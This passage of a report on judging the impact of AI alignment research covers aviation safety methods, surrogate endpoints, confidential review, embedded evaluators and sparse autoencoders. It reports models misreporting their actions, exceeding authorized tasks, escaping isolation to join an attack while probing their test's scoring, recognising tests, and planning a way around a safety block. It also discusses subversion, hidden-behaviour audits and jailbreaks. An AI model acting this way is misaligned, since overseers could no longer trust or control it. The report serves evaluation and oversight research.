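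The team started with accidents in which a crew flew a controllable aircraft into the ground. Analysts wrote out the chain of events in ten well-documented cases and identified 106 measures that might have helped. They estimated how effective each measure would be, and another group assessed whether it was affordable and practical. A permanent group then scored the severity of every accident in the team's data, estimated how much each measure would have reduced the risk of each accident, and tracked which measures were in place.

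Severity matters because many accidents kill few of the people on board. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) covers 65 accidents at US airlines, which together killed the equivalent of 13.9 full planeloads.

By 2007 the team estimated that its measures had reduced the risk by 73%. This figure is an estimate of how much of the risk in past accidents the measures would have removed, although Matthews presents it as the actual fall in risk. Team members scored measures that the team had chosen, so an outside check would have made the estimate more convincing.

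An alignment funder could copy this method, because the first analysis needed only ten well-documented accidents. Suppose a panel studies three AI incidents with severity scores of 5, 3 and 2, and estimates that the lie detector had a 40% chance of stopping the first, no chance of stopping the second and a 50% chance of stopping the third. The detector would have removed 0.4 × 5 + 0 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 of the 10 severity points, or 30%. If companies responsible for only half of AI use have adopted it, the figure is 15%.

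The panel can't add up the scores of several measures. If a detector had a 40% chance of stopping the most severe incident, a monitor had a 60% chance, and they failed independently, the probability of at least one stopping it would be 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 76%. Adding their scores would give 100%.

The method works best when future accidents resemble past ones. Aircraft had been flying into the ground for decades, so a measure that prevented these crashes was likely to remain useful. The most serious AI accidents may involve abilities that today's models lack, and a measure that would have stopped every incident of 2026 might do nothing to prevent such accidents.

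A measure can also become less effective after people adopt it. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes how pilots began to pay less attention to terrain warning systems because the systems sometimes raised alarms that pilots considered wrong or overcautious. The FAA and the airlines learned of this from voluntary reports and reduced the false alarms. Staff at an AI company could start to ignore the lie detector for the same reason, so a panel should update its scores with data on how people respond to the alarms.

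### Comparing periods and places

The FAA also reports that the fatality risk on US airlines fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. This figure is closer to a measurement of what happened than the team's 73%, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. The FAA credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities as well as the team's work. Chance may also have contributed, because the team formed after an unusually bad run of accidents, and such runs are usually followed by better years even if nobody does anything.

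Comparing places can account for some of these other causes. Suppose Company B turns on the lie detector in one country, where dangerous answers fall from 20 to 12 per 10,000. In a similar country without the detector, they fall from 20 to 17 because of other changes to the model. The detector's effect is then a reduction of 8 − 3 = 5 per 10,000. Choosing at random which users get the detector would be better, because two countries can differ in ways nobody thought to check.

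AI companies often introduce new features to some users before others, so they could run this comparison for common failures with little extra work. The comparison doesn't work for catastrophes, because there is no rate to compare and a catastrophe that starts with one company's model could harm people everywhere, including in the comparison group.

### Drugs that improved the measurement and killed patients

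An assessor who can't observe the final harm will be tempted to rely on test scores. In medicine, an early measurement used in place of the final outcome, such as blood pressure for stroke, is called a *surrogate endpoint*. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the main warning against trusting surrogates too easily.

After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, these can develop into a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. It therefore seemed reasonable to expect that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would save lives. In the trial, which began in 1987, doctors first tested whether a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats. They then gave the patients it worked for either the drug or a placebo.

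Journal Watch (1991) gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs caused nearly five extra deaths per 100 patients, even though they had worked as measured by the surrogate endpoint.

According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to dangerous heart rhythms, particularly in people with heart disease. US regulators still approved it in 1985 for another rhythm disorder. Investigators later stopped the trial of a third drug as well because more patients died on it, even though it suppressed the extra beats. The philosopher Bennett Holman blames the drug companies' financial interests for much of what went wrong. AI companies have a similar interest in tests that make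 their models look safe.

An assessor who applied the payback framework to these drugs in 1988 would have found good papers, regulatory approval and doctors prescribing the drugs. Only the trial showed that the final effect was negative.

### When to trust a surrogate

The heart trial suggests conditions to check before relying on a surrogate. The table applies them to the drugs and to a plan to judge a model by how rarely the lie detector catches it lying.

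| Condition | Heart drugs | Lie detector score |
|---|---|---|
| Without treatment, the measurement predicts the outcome | Met: patients with more extra beats were more likely to die | Unknown until someone compares past models' scores with the harm they did |
| The treatment doesn't affect the outcome in other important ways | Not met: the drugs caused fatal rhythms themselves | Doubtful if the company trains the model to score well, since it may learn to lie undetected |
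| In trials of several different treatments, a bigger gain on the measurement went with a better outcome | Untested: nobody had run such trials | Possible for common failures, impossible for catastrophes |

Blood pressure is a good surrogate for stroke mainly because it meets the last condition. Researchers have tested several kinds of drugs that lower it in different ways, and in general the more a drug lowered blood pressure, the fewer strokes its users had. A drug with a new mechanism could still be an exception.

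Assessors also have to check which cases are missing from the measurement. McCredie and Scales (2016), in *Surrogate endpoints and competing risk of death in cardiac arrest research*, point out that many patients die before doctors can assess their brain recovery. If a treatment kills the sickest patients, the average survivor will look healthier. Similarly, a company that reports results only for answers the detector could score may leave out the strangest and most dangerous ones.

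AI companies could find out within a few years whether safety test scores are good surrogates for the rates of common failures. Before each release, a company would record the model's scores, and afterward the rate at which users encountered each kind of failure. After a dozen releases, it could see which scores had predicted the failures. Researchers can't do this for catastrophic deception, so a good score on a test for it should count only as evidence of progress on that test. A claim that risk fell also needs an argument for why the test should still work on more capable models.

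### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results. Free Press Journal reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two unnamed safety evaluations. According to Rai, it sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

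The model had also become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and letting it work through obstacles. Like a doctor who looked only at the extra heartbeats, an assessor who looked only at the laziness score would have recorded progress.

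Finding a fault before release is an output of testing, and the company's decision not to release the model is an outcome. That decision averts harm only if users would have been worse off with the new model than with whatever they use instead. In this case, many would presumably keep using the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which has problems of its own. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations.

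Suppose, using invented figures, that the new model would have misreported its actions in 0.6% of tasks and the old one misreports them in 0.4%. With 10 million tasks a month, the new model would have produced 20,000 more false reports. If one in 100 false reports causes a real loss, that is 200 extra losses a month. If OpenAI would have noticed the problem and withdrawn the model after two weeks anyway, the tests averted about 100 losses in total. An assessor who ignored the old model and the likely withdrawal would have estimated 600 losses a month. The assessor should also count what users lost by not getting a model that completes more tasks.

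Alignment researchers who want credit for the decision would have to support several separate claims:

| Claim | Public evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tests found the fault | Jain's statements | The names and results of the tests |
| Alignment research made the tests possible | None | Where the tests came from, and whether OpenAI would have built them anyway |
| The results changed the decision | Jain's explanation | Whether OpenAI would have released the model without the summer's incidents and the scrutiny that followed |
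| Users avoided harm | The model did worse than its predecessor | Failure rates in real use for both models |
| The risk of catastrophe fell | None | What OpenAI does with the model internally and in later versions |

The last claim is the weakest. OpenAI plans to investigate the problem and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends, so the same weakness could return in a later release. Canceling a release also doesn't prevent accidents that happen before release. The agent that reached the chatbot on 20 September, for example, was a different model that was still in training.

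The decision is also evidence against some alignment research. OpenAI trains its models to stay within their instructions and to report honestly, and this time the training didn't work well enough. An assessor could therefore count the decision in favor of research on testing and against the training methods OpenAI used. A funder who reads only the groups' own reports will probably hear about the tests but not about the problems with the training.

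A funder should ask how many faults testers missed rather than reward them for the number they found, since a careless company gives its testers more to find. Suppose two teams test the same model separately, one finds 40 faults, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all faults, which puts the total near 60. Together the teams found 50, leaving about 10 undiscovered. If both teams use similar tests, they will tend to miss the same faults, and this estimate will be too low. An assessor should therefore check how differently the teams worked before giving testers credit for a safe release.

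## Assessing confidential and classified research

OpenAI hasn't published the names or results of the tests that led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't judge those tests or the research behind them. Assessors of military and commercial research have dealt with secrecy for much longer. They mostly rely on reviewers who are allowed to read everything, on redacted versions that an outsider confirms, or on an internal review whose procedure an outsider checks.

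### Reviewers who may read everything

Some research submitted to the REF is open only to people with a government security clearance. REF 2029 describes how a university can still submit a case study about it:

1. The university asks the REF director for permission in advance. It describes the research or impact in broad terms and states how sensitive the material is and what clearance a reader needs.
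2. The director consults the panel chairs. They must be able to find assessors who have the clearance, the expertise and no direct conflict of interest.
3. Those assessors read the case study through a secure channel. The rest of the panel sees only an outline, and the REF team publishes no details.

The second step would often fail in a small field. Of the 40 people in the earlier example who could judge AI control research, seven had no conflict of interest. If two of the seven had clearance, the average of their scores would have a reliability of only about 0.33.

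Cleared assessors may also grade more generously or harshly than the rest of the panel, and nobody outside could tell. REF 2029 plans to include enough cleared assessors in its wider pool to compare the grading of classified and unclassified case studies. An alignment funder could do the same by asking the reviewers of its secret projects to also grade a few public ones.

The National Academies organized outside reviews of the US Army Research Laboratory, some of whose work is sensitive. Panels of experts visited the laboratory, questioned its researchers and published regular assessments, which were generally favorable but criticized particular projects. The panels were asked to judge scientific and technical quality, so their reports don't establish whether the research helped soldiers. Visiting panels also depend on the laboratory's staff to show them the work, so they could miss projects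 they aren't told about.

### Redacted versions and outside corroboration

Most confidential research in the REF is commercially sensitive, and the ordinary panels assess it. The university needs permission from the research sponsor to submit it, and everyone involved in the assessment must keep it confidential. The university can exclude panel members who have a conflict of interest, and a panel chair can keep members from seeing a company's intellectual property, for example because they work on something similar. After the assessment, the REF team destroys whatever the university marked as confidential.

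REF 2029 (2025) applies similar rules to research outputs. A university can submit an unpublished report that it wrote for a company or government body, and the REF team leaves the report out of the published list.

King's College London's *REF 2021 Impact Case Study Guidance* shows how one university sorted its case studies:

| Level | Who can read the full text | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
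| Security-sensitive | Cleared assessors | Nothing |
| Redaction 1 | Panel members the university hasn't excluded | Nothing |
| Redaction 2 | The whole panel | Nothing |
| Partial redaction 3 | Panel members the university hasn't excluded | A redacted version |
| Partial redaction 4 | The whole panel | A redacted version |
| Standard | The whole panel | The full text |

Universities submitted 6,975 case studies in 2014, withheld 296 (4%) from publication and removed passages from another 428 (6%), according to King's College London and Digital Science's *The nature, scale and beneficiaries of research impact* (2015). They withheld 11% and redacted another 13% in engineering and the physical sciences, compared with 1% and 3% in the arts and humanities. Computer science is in the first group, so the share of alignment case studies withheld would probably be closer to 11% than to 4%.

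According to official figures for the next exercise, REF 2021, the public database held 6,361 of the 6,781 case studies, so about 6% were missing. Both percentages understate how much research is secret, because a university that couldn't get a sponsor's permission had to submit something else.

Redaction often removes the numbers readers need most. A published case study about the hypothetical lie detector might state that it found "[text removed for publication]" dangerous answers that other tests had missed, and readers could not tell whether the number was 6 or 600.

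An outsider who has read the full version can partly make up for redactions by confirming a weaker statement, such as that a removed number is above five. They should also confirm that the removed passages don't contradict the rest. A redacted account that mentions 6 successes is misleading if the missing paragraph describes 400 false alarms.

### Internal review with an outside check

Companies usually judge their own research. The drug company AstraZeneca examined its 2005–2010 projects to find out why so many had failed. It then began assessing new projects on five points, including whether they aimed at the right biological target and whether the drug was likely to be safe. Its staff later reported that the share of drug candidates that got through the last stage of clinical trials had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

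The internal reviewers could study abandoned projects that an outsider reading journals would have missed. But AstraZeneca's own staff wrote the account of the improvement, and there was no comparison group of similar projects judged the old way, so part of the improvement could have had other causes.

AstraZeneca also had an outside standard, since a drug has to work in large trials before regulators approve it. An alignment team at an AI company has no equivalent, so its internal reviews need more checking.

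An outside checker can assess an internal review without reading all the research. They can find out whether the reviewers received every project, including the failed ones, and whether anyone graded their own work. They can then compare a random sample of the reviewers' summaries with the original records. NSF's committees of visitors check grant decisions in a similar way.

Suppose a company's reviewers summarize 40 projects and 8 of the summaries are misleading. If the checker picks 10 at random, the chance of including at least one misleading summary is

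1 − (32/40 × 31/39 × … × 23/31) ≈ 92%.

If a company chooses which of its research summaries are checked, it can leave out all the misleading ones. The checker also has to understand the research well enough to notice when a summary is misleading.

### What alignment researchers don't publish

Alignment researchers keep work private for several reasons. Companies may treat a training method as a trade secret, or may not want to spend staff time on a paper. Some results are hazardous, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards, which would help attackers until the company fixes the weakness. Researchers may then announce the result without the details, so nobody else can replicate it. Other ideas circulate only in memos and shared documents.

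Unpublished negative findings are probably the most important gap for an assessor. If four of a company team's ten projects succeed, and the team publishes all four successes but only one of the six failures, the public record shows a success rate of 80% when the true rate is 40%.

Nobody has measured how much confidential research is missing from public assessments. The 2025 review of technical AI safety used only public information, and the reviewers warned that their picture was therefore off by an unknown factor. They also listed organizations that were active but had published no technical safety research that year.

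The reviewers' figures give one hint about the size of the gap. They listed only 16 pieces of work on adjusting models' behavior after initial training, which more than 500 people may do across the industry, but 22 on AI control, which has far fewer researchers. The comparison is rough because the reviewers selected work instead of counting all of it, and because much of what the 500 people do may not be research.

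Without revealing secrets, a company could give a better estimate of how much of its alignment research is public. Each team would report how many alignment projects it finished or abandoned in a year and how many of them it published. If the totals were 50 and 10, an assessor would know that the public record covers a fifth of those projects.

### What outsiders can see inside AI companies

**System cards.** With most major releases, the leading companies publish a system card, which reports the model's abilities, risks and test results. Some include results from outside testers. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, says that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, points out that a model can do serious harm inside the company long before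 release. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, and a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test.

This kind of testing is established but voluntary, and it assesses a product. To assess a training method, testers would also need a version of the model trained without that method. A company may have such versions from its own experiments, but testers who receive only the final model can't make the comparison.

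METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their test was scored.

METR completed this investigation, and its finding that the agents' isolation failed is useful evidence about containment research as well as about one incident. But an assessor can't learn from the findings which published containment methods OpenAI had tried, or had considered and rejected. By early October METR was also investigating incidents at Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR's proposed approach includes interviewing employees and studying the training conditions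 that may have encouraged the behavior. Studying training conditions would bring the investigation closer to assessing research.

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included independent external auditors. The table shows the companies' progress as of late November.

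| Commitment | Steps taken | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge | Named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator; gave METR employee-level access in October | Anthropic said in the fall that standards for access, reporting and funding were unsettled |
| OpenAI's pledge | Signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce for a first phase | Whether the evaluators will get as much access as employees |
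| White House accord | OpenAI presents its November agreements as meeting it | The accord is voluntary |

Accenture's independence is questionable. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays directly for Accenture's work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing trials with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

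METR doesn't have the same commercial ties, but its team is small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a leading AI company, because they would have to read a huge number of internal documents while designing their own tests and would inevitably leave some areas unexamined. He still prefers this arrangement to no access.

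OpenAI's agreements drew a similar response. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the four partners credible but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord without mentioning the promise, which he takes as a sign that the company may be retreating from it. He hopes the first phase will lead to fuller access.

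Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees in the fall, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Assessors can expect some staff to be cautious in interviews, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

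### Whether embedded evaluators can assess research

Embedded evaluators can in principle assess confidential research, because they can see what a company tried and why it made its choices. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo has a stake in the proposal because it is now one of OpenAI's evaluators, but a specific claim is easier to check than a general promise of safety.

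Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about *subversion*, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors under control. The claims all depend on alignment research, so an assessor could add a question about that research to each one. The second and third columns are additions to Apollo's list.

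| Developer's claim | Research it depends on | Question for an impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Training didn't reward subversion | Training methods | What did the company change in training because of this research? |
| Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency toward subversion | Safety tests, interpretability | Do the tests catch a model that was deliberately trained to subvert? |
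| The model never attempted subversion while the company used it internally | AI control, monitoring | How many staged attempts did the monitors catch? |
| The company would detect subversive reasoning | Methods that keep a model's reasoning readable | Has the company rejected a training method because it made the reasoning harder to read? |

Answers to the questions in the last column would be better evidence of impact than most outsiders have had. But embedded evaluators have little reason to ask them, because their job is to find out whether a model is dangerous, and they have too little time even for that. A funder could pay for another team member to record where each safeguard came from, provided the company agrees and the evaluators can publish the answers.

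### How to assess research with partial access

Suppose an assessor wants to know how many of Company B's alignment projects have changed the way it trains, tests or releases models.

1. **Get a list before asking for documents.** It should include abandoned projects and give each one's dates and staff time. If the titles are secret, numbers will do.
2. **Agree on the terms in writing.** They should specify what the company can remove from the final report, and should guarantee the assessor's right to state what was missing.
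3. **Choose what to read.** Whether they ask for every project or a random sample, the assessor should record each refusal, with the company's reason.
4. **Talk to staff without their managers.** The company should first confirm in writing that they may answer. The assessor should also talk to people who have left, within the limits of any confidentiality agreements.
5. **Check the redactions.** Someone whom both sides trust compares some of the redacted documents with the originals.
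6. **Report a range.** The assessor shouldn't assume that the hidden projects resemble the others.

In this invented case, the company has 40 projects. The assessor reads 28 in full and 6 in redacted form, and the company withholds the other 6. Of the 34 projects the assessor reads, 7 changed the company's practice. The share of all 40 that changed practice is therefore between 7/40 = 17.5%, if none of the withheld projects did, and 13/40 = 32.5%, if all of them did. This range assumes that the list of projects is complete and that the assessor judged the 34 correctly.

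The number of projects can also make access look better than it was. If the 6 hidden projects took up 240 of the team's 600 months of work, the assessor saw 85% of the projects but only 60% of the work. The report should include both figures, in a statement near the beginning:

We read 28 of the company's 40 projects in full and 6 with passages removed. The company withheld the other 6, which took up 40% of its staff time on alignment. It gave trade secrets as the reason for 4 and no reason for 2. It also removed two paragraphs from our draft, both about failed tests. Between 17.5% and 32.5% of the projects changed the company's practice. We can't rule out that a project we didn't see increased the risk of harm.

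The company is most likely to object to the sentence about the failed tests, so the assessor needs the written terms from the second step.

Sometimes the range is too wide to settle a decision. A funder might support similar work only if at least a quarter of the 40 projects, or 10, changed the company's practice. The assessor found 7, so the decision would depend on whether at least three of the six hidden projects did so too. The assessor could ask the company to let one trusted outsider read the evidence on those six and report only how many changed its practice.

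## Combining the evidence in an assessment of one alignment agenda

An assessor may have citation counts, interview notes, panel scores and a few internal company documents, and still has to work out what they show together. John Mayne developed *contribution analysis* for this purpose. The assessor writes down how the research was supposed to have its effect, then tests each step against the evidence and against other explanations. Mayne (2008) recommended the method in *Contribution analysis* for cases where an experiment isn't practical, which include most alignment research.

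### Mayne's six steps

BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis*, a guide for evaluators, describes six steps. For the invented lie detector, they would be:

1. **State the question** and how sure the answer has to be. For example, did the detector contribute to Company B's decision to retrain its model?
2. **Write the expected chain of effects**, from the paper to the company's tests to the decision. For each link, list what has to be true and what else could have produced the same result.
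3. **Gather the existing evidence** for each link.
4. **Write a first account** of the contribution, and ask where a skeptic would attack it.
5. **Look for the missing evidence**, starting with the weakest links.
6. **Revise the account**, and return to an earlier step if it is still weak.

*Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (Befani and Mayne, 2014) gives four conditions for concluding that a program contributed to an outcome. The causal chain must be plausible, the program must have done what it planned, the expected effects must have happened, and the assessor must have accounted for other influences. The second condition suits a training course better than research, because good researchers change their plans. An assessor of research can instead check that the group recorded its changes and the reasons for them.

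In one application, evaluators asked whether two forestry research centers had helped make forest management more sustainable in six Congo Basin countries. They interviewed 65 people, reviewed 130 documents and wrote three case studies. They concluded that the centers had contributed most through national management standards and the criteria for certifying timber companies. The method can support a finding like this, but it can't establish what percentage of the improvement the centers caused.

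### Weighing evidence by how surprising it is

Contribution analysis doesn't specify how much each piece of evidence should count. Befani and Mayne fill this gap with *process tracing*, a method from the study of historical events. The assessor estimates how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false. Dividing the first number by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, which updates the odds that the claim is true:

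odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that Company B added the detector because of the group's paper. A former group member at the company says that it did. The assessor would expect to hear this 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, because the witness wants the group to look good. The ratio of these two figures is 1.5, which raises the probability only to 60%. Suppose the assessor instead finds a dated note in the company's code that gives the paper as the reason for the new test. Engineers would leave such a note perhaps 40% of the time if the claim were true and 2% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 20, which raises the probability to 95%.

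If the assessor searches for the note and doesn't find it, the probability falls only to 38%, because most engineers wouldn't have written one anyway. Evaluators call evidence like the note a *smoking gun*, since finding it nearly proves the claim. Failing a *hoop test* refutes the claim, while passing it adds little support. If the claim is true, someone at the company must have known of the paper before the company added the test, so evidence that nobody did would refute it.

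The percentages are judgments, so an assessor can adjust them to reach a preferred answer. Befani and Stedman-Bryce, in *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, argue that explicit criteria reduce confirmation bias. They are more likely to do so if the assessor writes down the percentages before looking for the evidence and a second person estimates them separately.

### How sparse autoencoders work

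*Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) are a good agenda for testing the procedure because their supporters made ambitious claims, other researchers checked those claims, and at least one company uses SAEs. The 2025 review of technical AI safety listed 44 pieces of work on them, twice as many as on AI control.

When a language model reads a word, it represents the word as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each one responds to several unrelated things. An SAE is a small network that rewrites the list as a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero. Researchers hope that each entry, or *feature*, stands for one thing a person can name, such as "fictional content". *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

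- h = σ(W₁x + b₁) turns the activations x into features h. The function σ usually sets negative numbers to zero.
- x̂ = W₂h + b₂ tries to rebuild the activations from the features.
- The training process minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total size of the features. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

Some designs limit the number of active features directly. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4o, described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), had 2.1 million features and allowed 64 to be active at a time.

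In 2023, two research teams applied the method to language models. Anthropic's team used a one-layer model, then scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, the next year. Around then, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and do more basic science on them.

### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In 2025 the same team lowered the priority of basic SAE research. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained that there is no correct answer to check SAEs against, so the team had tested whether SAEs helped with a practical task. The task was detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (wording that gets around a model's safeguards) that the detector hadn't seen in training. The team compared SAEs with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained directly on a model's activations using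 labeled examples.

The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single SAE feature couldn't even fit its training data. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests the SAE had lost relevant information.

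The SAEs helped in one respect, by revealing irrelevant differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team corrected these differences, but Smith and colleagues thought they could have found the problem without SAEs, given more time. They speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, though they didn't call them useless.

Their decision also drew on outside work, including that of Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025). *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that adding SAE-based probes to a set of ordinary ones brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that promising early results had disappeared whenever they looked hard for a strong, simple alternative. They also wrote that they had wanted SAEs to win, which makes their negative result more convincing.

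Sam Marks of Anthropic disputed how DeepMind's team had interpreted its result. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce a better classifier than a linear probe, so the test couldn't show that SAEs had failed to find the model's concepts. Neel Nanda, who worked on both the DeepMind project and the probing paper, replied that the decision was based on several failures. He also thought the large gap meant the SAE had missed the right concept, whatever the reason.

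An assessor can use part of Marks's argument without settling the dispute. If even a perfect SAE could perform worse than a probe, then an SAE's worse performance is weak evidence about whether SAEs find the model's concepts. It is still strong evidence that a company should use a probe to detect harmful requests.

### Later results

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether SAEs find the right features, using artificial data built from known features. In the conference version, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Real activations may be easier or harder to split into features, but the result shows that good reconstruction is a poor proxy for finding the right ones. Smith and colleagues had already advised researchers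 to put much less effort into improving reconstruction scores.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs help find hidden misbehavior. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and taught them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

| Tools | Share of investigations that found the hidden behavior |
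|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus a tool that generates many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat plus the same kind of tool for writing the opening of the model's answers | 51.6% |

SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which uses SAEs, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. But the test was limited because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it saw SAE features from only 50 general prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an agent may fail to use a tool that gives it good evidence, so a skilled person might do better with SAEs than the agent did.

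Research on SAEs has continued. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) proposes using features from a set of reference models to audit new models.

### Use in audits before release

The clearest evidence of use comes from Anthropic, which examined the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 before releasing it. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes this as the first such audit of a leading model, to the company's knowledge. Researchers trained an SAE on a version of the model from partway through its later training, then compared which features were active in an early version and the final one. Features for fake or suspicious content had become much more active during safety tests, which suggested that the model increasingly represented the tests as artificial.

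When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, it sometimes behaved worse, for example by cooperating more with misuse, though still no worse than two earlier Claude models. A company that relies on test scores may therefore underestimate how badly a model behaves in real use.

But the SAE wasn't the only source of this finding. Anyone reading the model's answers could see it saying more and more often that it was being tested. A technique that compares the outputs of two models without an SAE pointed to the same change. The audit may have made Anthropic more careful about interpreting its tests, but the system card doesn't attribute any change in the release decision to the SAE.

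Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from 2026. Anthropic reports monitoring samples of the model's training transcripts for SAE features linked to deception, unsafe behavior and similar concepts. Software flagged transcripts in which a feature was unusually active, grouped them and discarded uninteresting cases, and people reviewed the most worrying ones. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems it found this way. It never trained the model directly on the features. Doing so could have taught the model to misbehave without activating them.

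In one flagged transcript, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature that Anthropic had labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it planned this. In another case, from Anthropic's investigation of overly aggressive behavior, features for evasion and secrecy were active while the model planned a way around a safety block, although its text mentioned neither. This is some evidence that SAEs can reveal what a transcript doesn't. However, an ordinary safety classifier also caught the workaround.

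Auditors also cannot always rely on a feature's label to predict what strengthening the feature will do. Strengthening one labeled "unsafe and risky code" made the model less likely to search for passwords and similar credentials, because the model refused more often. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased the bad behavior, but further strengthening reduced it.

### The chain of effects

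The table links this evidence in one chain. It includes the early hope that features would match the model's own concepts, though some supporters now think such a match is unnecessary.

| Claim | Evidence | Strongest rival explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs produce features that people can read | Researchers have labeled features in commercial models | Labels fit the strongest examples but not weaker activity | High for many features, low for all |
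| The features match the model's own concepts | Changing some features changes behavior | Rough approximations could do the same; most designs recovered under a tenth of known features in artificial data | Low |
| SAEs reveal things that simpler methods miss | They exposed flaws in datasets and suggested causes of misbehavior | Probes, text search and varied prompts often do as well or better | Low for detecting known problems, moderate for suggesting what to look for |
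| AI companies use SAEs before release | Two Anthropic system cards | Anthropic may emphasize its own method, but is unlikely to have invented its use | Very high for Anthropic |
| This use changed how a company trained a model | Anthropic says it fixed some problems that SAE features flagged | Other checks would have found the same problems | High that it made changes, about one in three that it needed SAEs |
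| The changes made serious harm less likely | None public | The models would have been just as safe without SAEs | No basis for an estimate |

The "one in three" is a process-tracing estimate, based on rough judgments, of the probability of the claim that SAEs led Anthropic to fix training problems it would otherwise have missed. Simpler methods had matched SAEs in most of the 2025 tests, so 30% is a reasonable starting point. Anthropic's statement that it fixed flagged problems might be 80% likely if the claim is true and 40% likely if other checks would have found the problems. That ratio of 2 raises the probability to 46%. The *AuditBench* result might be 40% likely if the claim is true and 70% likely if it is false, which lowers the probability to 33%.

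The two pieces of evidence almost cancel out, so the assessor should look for something more decisive. One example is a record of an SAE flagging a serious training problem that every other check had missed. Such a record might be 50% likely if the claim is true and 2% likely if it is false, so finding one would raise the probability that the claim is true from 33% to 92%. Anthropic could search its records for such a case, and an outside evaluator with access could confirm it.

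### Verdict

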